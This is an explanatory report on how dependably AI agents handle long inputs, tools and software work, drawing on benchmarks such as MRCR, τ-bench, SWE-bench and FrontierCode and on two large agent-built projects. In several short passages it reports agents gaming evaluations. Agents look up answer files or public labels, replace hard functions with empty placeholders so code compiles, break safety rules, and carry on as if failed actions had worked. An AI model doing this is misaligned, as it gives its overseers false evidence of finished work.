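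| Model | Date | Up to 128,000 tokens | 128,000–256,000 | Around 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 18.4% | – | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 58.0% | – | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | – | 10.8% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 77.0% | 45.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 85.6% | 77.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 93.0% | 76.0% |
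| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 90.3% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | – | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 86.0% | 79.3% | 36.6% |

Only large gaps in this table mean much, because testers used different settings. *Long Context Benchmarks* lists three scores for GPT-5.2 at 256,000 tokens, ranging from 63.9% to 77.0%.

Some of the gaps are very large, though. At a million tokens, Sonnet 4.6 scored more than three times as high as Sonnet 4.5, released five months earlier. Both are in the same line of models, so Anthropic's improvement didn't come just from comparing a bigger model with a smaller one. Google's scores improved quickly up to 128,000 tokens but did not improve at a million between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

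GPT-5.2 scored nearly perfectly on short inputs and still did well at 256,000 tokens, the longest length tested. GPT-5.4 performed about the same up to that length, but its score fell to 57.5% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and to 36.6% beyond that. This weakness had not shown up in GPT-5.2's results because its window was smaller.

### Following links across the whole input

GraphWalks gives the model a long list of one-way links between points with random names. The easier task is to name every point that links directly to a given one (its parents). The harder task is a breadth-first search, where the model must find every point exactly a certain number of steps away. It has to go back through the input for each step, and if it misses a point early, it may miss others further along. The model loses marks both for leaving out correct points and for including wrong ones.

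Anthropic reported results for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 added newer results in June.

| Model | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, 1 million | Search, 256,000 | Search, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.0% | 50.2% | 44.9% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.1% | 71.1% | 61.5% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1% | 58.5% | 73.7% | 45.4% |
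| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96% | 97.5% | 91.1% | 79.4% |

Anthropic's best score on the million-token search roughly tripled in about nine months. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less certain because Anthropic took that model's scores from OpenAI. For its own models, Anthropic reworded an ambiguous instruction and changed the scoring to credit correct empty answers, both of which could have raised Claude's scores.

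Developers have since moved towards tests that look more like work. The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has one test, ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation. Fable 5.1 scored 87.6%, against 86.3% for Fable 5. Some runs filled the whole million-token window, but the score depends on programming skill as well as the use of long inputs.

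### Combining everything

The answers in the tests above depend on a small part of the input, or on exact links between names. Many real questions require a little judgement about every item, such as how many of several thousand customer complaints are about delivery. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such questions. Half of it consists of long lists of short texts that the model must classify and count. The other half uses transcripts of a *Dungeons & Dragons* show, with questions about dice rolls and spells that fans had tallied by hand.

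Each judgement is easy, because the researchers removed examples that two modest models both got wrong. Most frontier models still scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens, even though a wrong count earned partial credit (75% for being off by one, about 6% for being off by ten). When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label beside every item, leaving the model only to find the relevant ones and count them, scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. The main difficulty was therefore combining the items rather than classifying them.

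Reasoning helped a lot with long sums but sometimes hurt performance here. Models started labeling every item in writing and used up their reasoning allowance before answering. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no answer to 64% of the list questions for this reason, and Gemini 3 Pro gave none to 45%.

GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of these questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. So GPT-5.2 answered about 17% of all the questions correctly and GPT-5 about 37%, even though GPT-5.2 was very strong on MRCR. Declining to answer may still be better than giving a wrong total.

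Later Oolong scores are harder to interpret because models may find the answers in public data. In *LCM* (2026), one task was to count how many of 3,182 questions were about an "entity". Opus 4.6, running as an agent, identified the public dataset that the questions came from and matched them all against its published labels. The researchers stopped scoring tasks where this happened.

A newer test suggests that models have improved slowly at understanding whole discussions. *LongSocialBench* (2026) measures how well models understand online threads that they can read in full. Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, averaged 60.0%, barely ahead of GPT-5, from August 2025, at 58.3%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the scores to 66.7% for Opus 4.7 and 60.8% for GPT-5.

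### Length does harm even when the model finds the facts

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on maths, question answering and coding. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly, their performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, within the lengths their developers claimed to support. Placing the evidence immediately before the question didn't prevent the drop. The researchers propose having the model first copy out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from that shorter input.

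Chroma, a database company, tested 18 models on tasks of constant difficulty, changing only the length of the input. Performance again fell as the input grew, though unevenly. Chroma has a commercial reason to favour short, selected inputs, but its result agrees with the other study.

Both studies are from 2025, and the best newer models lose less as inputs get longer. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 tokens and a million, while the Chinese model GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 to 5.8. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, but its context window holds 200,000, so part of that drop may come from text that didn't fit.

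### How agents work around the limit

An agent on a long job, such as a large software project, can produce more text than any context window holds. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. Anthropic tested this on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Opus 4.6 summarised whenever its context reached 50,000 tokens, and could use up to ten million tokens in total. On very hard questions, raising this limit from one million to ten million improved results meaningfully. Opus 4.5 also benefited from a higher limit, but Sonnet 4.5 did not, which suggests that only the newer or larger models could work well from their own summaries.

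A summary loses details that the model didn't rate as important at the time. One customer quoted in Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* had to compact, or summarise, the context as soon as users loaded large files, "losing fidelity on exactly the work that mattered most." Anthropic chose the customers it quoted to promote its larger window, and said that such summarising was no longer needed. Three months later, when Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on BrowseComp, it still compacted the context at 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the window, so that the model could work past a million tokens in total.

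Agents can also keep notes and documents in files and open them when needed. This preserves the exact wording, but it helps only if the agent checks the files and searches for the right thing. Anthropic's list of Mythos 5's shortcomings includes a case where the model risked disrupting a meeting without first checking its memory, which contained a solution.

Searching can also miss facts that are scattered through a text. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and a way to run code, and allowed it up to five steps to answer questions about the game transcripts. It scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read the transcripts instead. The setup was basic, and a better search agent would probably narrow the gap.

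A lead agent can instead divide the job among sub-agents, each with its own window. With Mythos 5, a team of ten agents scored 4.2 points higher on BrowseComp than a single agent and finished 2.7 times as fast overall, but used more tokens. On a typical easier question the team was slower, because coordinating took more time than dividing the work saved. In one of Anthropic's setups, each sub-agent sees only the lead's instructions, not the original task, so it has no access to any requirement the lead leaves out. Splitting a job also separates facts that need to be considered together. The makers of a code-review agent told Anthropic that the agent had lost track of dependencies between files when it had to read large changes in pieces.

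### What became dependable

By early 2026, the best models could usually find a particular passage in an input of a few hundred thousand tokens, even among close imitations. By June, Mythos 5 could also follow direct links across a million tokens almost without error. The same companies' earlier models had accepted inputs of that length but handled them badly, so these are real gains in using long inputs.

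Jobs that need many such lookups are harder. If we treat Opus 4.6's MRCR scores as success rates and assume errors are independent, it would get ten lookups in a row right about 48% of the time at 256,000 tokens and 6% at a million. Most companies' models did worse than Opus 4.6 at full length.

Models did not become dependable at counting, comparing or summing up thousands of items in a single reading. Errors in a total are also harder to catch than errors in a quotation, which a user can look up, because checking a total means redoing the count. It is safer to have an agent label the items in small batches and add up the labels with a program. Bertsch and colleagues note that this could work for their lists, but not easily for the game transcripts, where the meaning of a line often depends on something said much earlier.

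## How dependably can models use tools and operate computers?

An agent uses tools to search its own notes, issue a refund or fill in a spreadsheet. A mistake can change something outside the conversation and may be hard to undo. An agent that handles nine out of ten refunds correctly can still send a lot of money to the wrong people.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to cancel an order. The model and its scaffold work through the request like this:

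1. The scaffold puts descriptions of the available tools into the model's context. Each has a name, a plain-language explanation and a schema, which lists the inputs the tool needs. A tool called "get order", for example, might need an order number.
2. The model writes a structured request, containing the tool's name and the order number, instead of an ordinary reply.
3. The scaffold recognises the request and runs the matching program.
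4. The scaffold adds the program's result to the context, for example that the order shipped yesterday.
5. The model reads the result, then calls another tool, asks the customer a question or finishes.

A model operates a desktop through the same loop. It calls tools to click a point on the screen, type text or take a screenshot, and it sees the new screen after each action.

A model gets an error message immediately if its request is badly formed, but not if the request is well formed and cancels the wrong order.

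### A common way to connect tools

Without a shared standard, developers need a separate connector for each pairing of an application and a tool. Connecting 10 applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 connectors. With a standard, each application and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of 110.

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a standard way to connect applications to tools. The owner of a tool runs a small program called an MCP server, and any application that supports MCP can connect to it. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification defines how the application requests the list of tools, calls one and gets the result back. It also defines the fields of a tool description, such as the tool's name and input schema.

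The Model Context Protocol (MCP) spread quickly. By December 2025, the project counted 10,000 active servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of its developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it. That month, in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, Anthropic announced that it was handing MCP to a fund it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation. Automated software builds can inflate download counts, but support from direct competitors is good evidence that MCP had become the usual way to connect tools. MCP made tools easier to attach but did not improve a model's judgement about when to use them.

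### Testing an agent on a customer

An agent can write a polite, plausible message without having done the job, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) checks the records. A second language model plays a customer, and the agent has a set of tools and a policy to follow. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in, regardless of how the agent got there. The shop version has 500 users, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which change records, according to *CAST* (2026).

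GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks in June 2024. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 81% on the shop tasks and 58% on a second set about an airline. Part of that gap probably came from flaws in the test. Later checks found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong expected results and ambiguous instructions. An agent could handle such a task correctly and still be marked as failing, so a near-perfect score on the original set would have been suspicious.

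*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) tests agents on tasks where the customer also has tools. When a phone has no data connection, for instance, the agent can look up the account, but only the customer can change the phone's settings, so the agent has to work out the fix and talk the customer through it. The new telecom set has 114 tasks. Agents performed significantly worse when they had to guide a user than when they did everything themselves.

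### Many tools, a desktop and the open web

Customer-service tests give the agent a small set of relevant tools, while *MCP-Atlas* (2026) uses 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. Its 1,000 tasks include plausible tools that the agent doesn't need. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) has 108 tasks across 32 applications, with vague instructions like those real users give. A typical task took Claude Sonnet 4 about 27 rounds of tool calls. All the models tested struggled most with handling long contexts and keeping track of errors that tools returned.

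*OSWorld* (2024) tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer. Its 369 tasks use ordinary programs and often require moving between them. A script checks the result. People completed about 72% of the tasks, while the best model at the time completed 12%. The people were computer science students who hadn't seen the tasks before, so experienced users of the programs might do better.

BrowseComp, the web-research test that Anthropic used to try out compaction, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers confirmed that existing models, including an early version of OpenAI's research agent, couldn't answer them. Early scores were therefore low partly because of how the writers chose the questions.

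Scores on four of the tests described so far rose a lot in 14 months or less. The early 2026 figures are OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.4, released in March.

| Test | Score in 2025 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, June) | 98.9% |
| Tool Decathlon | 38.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, October) | 54.6% |
| OSWorld | 38.1% (OpenAI's computer-using agent, January) | 75.0% |
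| BrowseComp | 51.5% (OpenAI's deep research, April) | 82.7% |

The two OSWorld scores aren't strictly comparable, because the later one is from a corrected version of the test. GPT-5.4 scored slightly above the human baseline. The telecom test is saturated, since a model with one or two failures in 114 tasks has almost no room to improve.

Models still fail many customer service tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of office support. An agent also failed if it made changes it shouldn't have. Claude Opus 5, the best model they tested, averaged 66.5%, and GPT-5.4 averaged 65.4%. A model's score in one business was a poor predictor of its score in another. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of attempts at retail tasks but only 8% at car insurance tasks.

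Newer models seem to make fewer mistaken changes to records. Li and colleagues sorted each model's failures by type, including updates that went through but left the records wrong. Such updates made up 27.8% of failures for OpenAI's o3-pro, from 2025, and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. Since o3-pro failed about 81% of its attempts and Opus 5 about 34%, this type of failure occurred in roughly 22% of o3-pro's attempts and under 1% of Opus 5's. In most of the other failures, the agent did not recover after a tool returned an error or a search found nothing, and sometimes it also carried on as if the action had worked.

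### Why an average can't show dependability

Pass^k is the chance that a model succeeds at a task in all *k* attempts. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, its pass^k is *pᵏ*. A benchmark's pass^k score is the average of *pᵏ* over all its tasks.

Two models can both succeed on 90% of attempts and still have very different pass^8 scores. If the first has a 90% chance of solving every task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the second always solves 80% of the tasks and solves each of the rest half the time, its average is also 90% (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), but its pass^8 is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5⁸, or about 80%.

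For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same chance of success, and highest when the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. A model that averages 90% can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%. A model that always solves the same tasks is much easier to use, because once people find out which tasks those are, they can delegate them and do the others themselves. METR's 80% time horizons are a milder requirement, since they allow one failure in every five attempts.

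Testers usually run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. This share is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The estimate is accurate when averaged over many tasks but very noisy for a single task. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains no failure, so the estimate is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* takes this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%.

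Two models in Li and colleagues' test, which ran every task 20 times, closely resemble the invented pair. A company choosing by average score would see no real difference between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 58.3%, and the Chinese model Kimi K3, at 57.4%. But GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 attempts on 46.9% of tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on only 17.6%.

The better model for a task depends on whether the user can check the result and try again. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding test with five runs per task, GPT-6 Astra was perfect in all five runs on 15 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on nine, but Opus 5.5 succeeded at least once on more tasks. Retrying is often fine for code, which the user can test before accepting, but an agent that has already sent a payment can't simply try again.

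### Did reliability rise as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic attempt to measure how dependable AI agents are in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They took four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve measures of them.

| Aspect | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use a similar mix of actions, take them in a similar order and cost about the same |
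| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changes of data format and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is higher on tasks it gets right, plus a score combining the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that have no known errors. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked each agent afterwards to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

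Their formula for consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The formula keeps consistency separate from accuracy, so an agent that fails every run also scores 1.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and close to none on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well, but rewording a question could lower their accuracy, especially on GAIA. Agents' stated confidence moved closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA it did not become better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

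In the study, reliability improved substantially, though less than accuracy. The usual summary, that accuracy soared and reliability stood still, overstates the difference because the two scores have different amounts of room to rise. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which has the study's final results, the least accurate agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate has 80.0% and 0.85. Reliability starts high because it includes robustness, where all 15 agents score at least 0.84. Between the least and most accurate agents, the gap to a perfect score shrinks by about three-quarters for accuracy and about half for reliability.

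The study's preprint also had a mistake in its consistency formula that scored every task with mixed results as zero. In the corrected data, the four agents with accuracy above 74% are also the four most consistent, at 0.81 to 0.87. The only other agent close to them, at 0.80, is the least accurate one, which is consistent mostly because it fails so often. This suggests that accuracy and consistency do rise together once agents get good enough.

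The researchers also fixed leaks in GAIA. An agent could read the folder containing the answer file, and many went straight to websites that host copies of the test. Accuracy scores from before the fix may therefore be too high, and the same could be true of any web research test whose answers are online.

In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they could be wrong, since a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. For unsupervised high-stakes work, they want agents to succeed on 99.9% to 99.999% of attempts. That is a reasonable standard for payments or infrastructure, and no agent in any of these tests comes near it.

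### What later tests add

Later results on repeated runs are more encouraging. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had an average success rate of 46.3% but passed all 20 attempts on only 11.8% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra's average was 12 points higher, and the share of tasks it passed every time was about 35 points higher. Between these two OpenAI models, consistency improved much faster than average success, the opposite of what Rabanser and colleagues found on GAIA.

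*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a set of 467 long tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones, also found the best models consistent. Their scores fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 points when they had to pass a task in all five runs, while the score of GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, fell by 26.3 points. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same Princeton researchers, found a similar pattern when agents had to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. Of the five OpenAI models it compared, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the most accurate was also the most consistent.

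But a user couldn't have relied on these agents' stated confidence to decide which results to check. The agents passed 93% of runs but gave an average confidence of 32%, and none was better than guessing at telling its successes from its failures. The scaffold also mattered a lot. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks with OpenAI's Codex software and 51% with a scaffold from the researchers' own project.

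Difficult conditions remain a bigger problem than random variation. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gave models the same tasks with and without hazards in the environment. The five best models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, nearly twice the drop of the five weakest. Retrying didn't make up for this. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the tasks without hazards in one attempt, but only 44% of those with hazards even with four attempts at each. Rabanser and colleagues had found agents robust to faults but warned that their tests covered only some of the disruptions agents meet in practice. The hazard results suggest those tests were too mild.

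Models also still make elementary mistakes, even without tools. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested them on questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right in single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across groups of closely related questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, which is a concern for agents that work by looking at a screen.

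ShellBench, released on 24 November 2026, comes closer to ordinary office work. Its 100 tasks use short requests and untidy folders of emails, receipts and spreadsheets. Even agents running the leading models failed to fully complete about four tasks in ten, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports 2,589 safety failures among 26,151 otherwise correct runs, or about one in ten.

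## What software work did agents become able to finish?

A coding agent, unlike one that issues refunds, can test much of its work before anyone relies on it. Researchers can use the same kind of tests to score the work automatically. Coding scores rose very quickly in 2025, but passing the tests turned out to be easier than writing code that a project's owners would accept.

### How an agent fixes a bug

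A software project keeps its files, and the history of changes to them, in a repository. Suppose an agent receives the repository of Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, and a report that Django accepts usernames ending in an invisible line break. The agent would typically work like this:

1. It searches the repository for the code that checks usernames and reads it.
2. It runs a short script with a bad username to confirm the fault.
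3. It edits the pattern that valid usernames have to match.
4. It runs the project's tests. If one fails, it reads the error message and revises its edit.
5. It submits the change as a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers can merge into the main version, send back or refuse.

The agent can rerun the tests as often as needed, so many mistakes take only another round of edits to fix, but the tests won't reveal faults they don't cover.

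### SWE-bench Verified

The Django report is one of 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose scores became standard in AI companies' announcements. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the original SWE-bench, from 2023, paired problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects with the changes that resolved them. Many reports were vague or came with unfair tests, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

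The agent sees the report and the repository as it was before the fix, but not the tests it has to pass. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed, such as one that tries a username with a line break. Others already pass on the old code and check that the agent's changes haven't broken other features. Epoch AI describes the problems as mainly simple bugs in a small set of well-known projects.

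In early 2025 the leading models solved 40% to 52% of the SWE-bench tasks, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The best score reached 74.9% by about August and 80.9% by February 2026. On those figures alone, progress seems to have slowed sharply in the second half of the year.

That month OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score, partly because many of the tests were faulty. Its reviewers examined 138 problems that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test requires a function named "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so it rejects correct fixes that use any other name. The tests for another problem check for three faults, although its description covers only one.

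These 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set. If no fair attempt could solve any of them, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best models were within three points of that, so their slow progress after August is poor evidence that coding ability was levelling off.

OpenAI's other reason was that some of the answers were in models' training data. The repositories are public, and AI companies train on them. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and each reproduced details of some original fixes. Gemini reproduced the report and the corrected pattern for the Django problem when given only its identification number.

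GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included an option that the hidden tests required but the report left out. Together they are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses, but the last few points of improvement had become impossible to interpret.

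### Harder tests

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The reviewers again found overly strict tests and missing requirements, and this time also found loose tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

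A model that scores 80.3% fails only 19.7% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Loose tests can explain some of these passes, since human reviewers named them as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark. In other cases the model presumably guessed or remembered a requirement that the task didn't state. The score is therefore a bad estimate of how many real tasks a model could do. The 57-point rise is better evidence of progress, because the broken tasks were there from the start and OpenAI found far less sign of memorised answers here than in SWE-bench Verified.

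Terminal-Bench gives agents jobs to do through a computer's command line. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), from a company that sells a coding agent called Devin, compares models on an older and a newer version of it in September 2026:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
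| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |

All six models score within five points of one another on the older version, which is saturated, but their scores span nearly 38 points on the newer one. Models with similar high scores on a saturated test can therefore differ greatly in ability. Cognition's own SWE-2, for example, ranks first on the older version and fourth on the newer one.

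### Would a maintainer accept the change?

To compare test results with human judgement, METR recruited active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. Together they covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. They reviewed 296 changes by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of these changes and failed the other 31, which METR included to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. It found that they had done so on only one of the 27 problems involved.

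METR asked the maintainers to review the changes as they normally would, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. As its one allowance for the models, it told the maintainers to ignore their usual requirement that a change include its own tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average human fix as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. METR used the 68% as its baseline, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, METR would count that as 50%.

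Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, a model's adjusted acceptance rate over all the problems was 24 percentage points below its SWE-bench score.

The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, it broke other parts of the program, or it didn't properly fix the reported problem. The faults in code from Anthropic's models became less serious over time. Many attempts that would have failed the tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed them with Opus 4 and fell short only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality.

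The rejection rate may overstate the models' limits, because they had one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments, while human contributors usually revise their work. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the complaints. But the jobs were also small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average, and larger changes give a maintainer more to object to.

The study is much weaker evidence about the trend. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, the only model that hadn't been the best at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

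Even if the share of changes that maintainers accepted really did rise by fewer percentage points than test scores, it could have grown just as fast proportionally. If maintainers always accepted half of the changes that passed, a rise in test scores from 40% to 80% would raise the accepted share from 20% to 40%, so both would double. Test scores clearly overstated what agents could deliver, but we can't tell from METR's data whether they also overstated how fast agents were improving. The data also don't cover the models of late 2025 and early 2026, since the newest model in the study is from September 2025.

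The FrontierCode benchmark is based on this kind of review. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how Cognition had more than 20 open-source maintainers write 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. Every task has blockers, which are faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the change. A solution with any blocker scores zero, and other solutions get a weighted score that also counts style and readability, among other things. Some checks go beyond ordinary tests. For example, the agent must write its own tests that fail on the original code, and it may not change unrelated files.

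In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Where a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the others directly. The output looks the same now, but if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the other lines would still appear on the screen.

In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Since each set contains the next, it must have scored about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. These two estimates are approximate because Cognition reports each model at its best reasoning setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, scored 4.7% on the hardest 50.

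Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks in October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines and 67% more files on average than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, and Grok 4.7's fell from 47.6% to 28.6%. A mergeable solution can still lose marks for style, so Opus 5.5 must have cleared all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts on the new version.

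Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also makes its grading hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI labels its *FrontierCode 1.1* entry "Not enough info" and its SWE-bench Verified entry "Flawed".

### Two jobs too big for a benchmark

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described using agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. In May, Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into another programming language. Both jobs were far larger than any benchmark task, and both engineers published what went wrong.

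| | C compiler | Bun translation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable 5, before release |
| Agents at once | 16 | about 64 at peak |
| Duration | 2 weeks | 11 days |
| Cost at public prices | just under $20,000 | about $165,000 |
| Size of the result | 100,000 lines | about 1 million lines added |

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini explains that each agent ran in an endless loop. It chose a task, claimed it by writing a small file, did the work and merged the result, and then a new session started with an empty context. The agents had no internet access and no manager. Carlini set the goal and some of the design, then spent most of his effort on tests to keep the agents on course without a person watching.

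The finished compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

It was still no replacement for an established compiler. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC, the standard free compiler, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. To build Linux for ordinary PC processors, it needed GCC to compile the code for one start-up step, because its own version came to over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Carlini tried hard to get several such faults fixed but didn't fully succeed. By then, new features and fixes were frequently breaking things that had worked.

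Bun was a different kind of job, because a complete working version already existed in 535,496 lines of Zig. The agents had to translate it from Zig, which requires programmers to manage memory by hand, into Rust, which catches many memory mistakes automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes spending about three hours with Claude on translation rules and then trying them on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by the failing tests.

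Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and usually changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. About two minutes into the first full run, agents began using commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work, which Sumner then banned. Later, when told to get the code to compile, the agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

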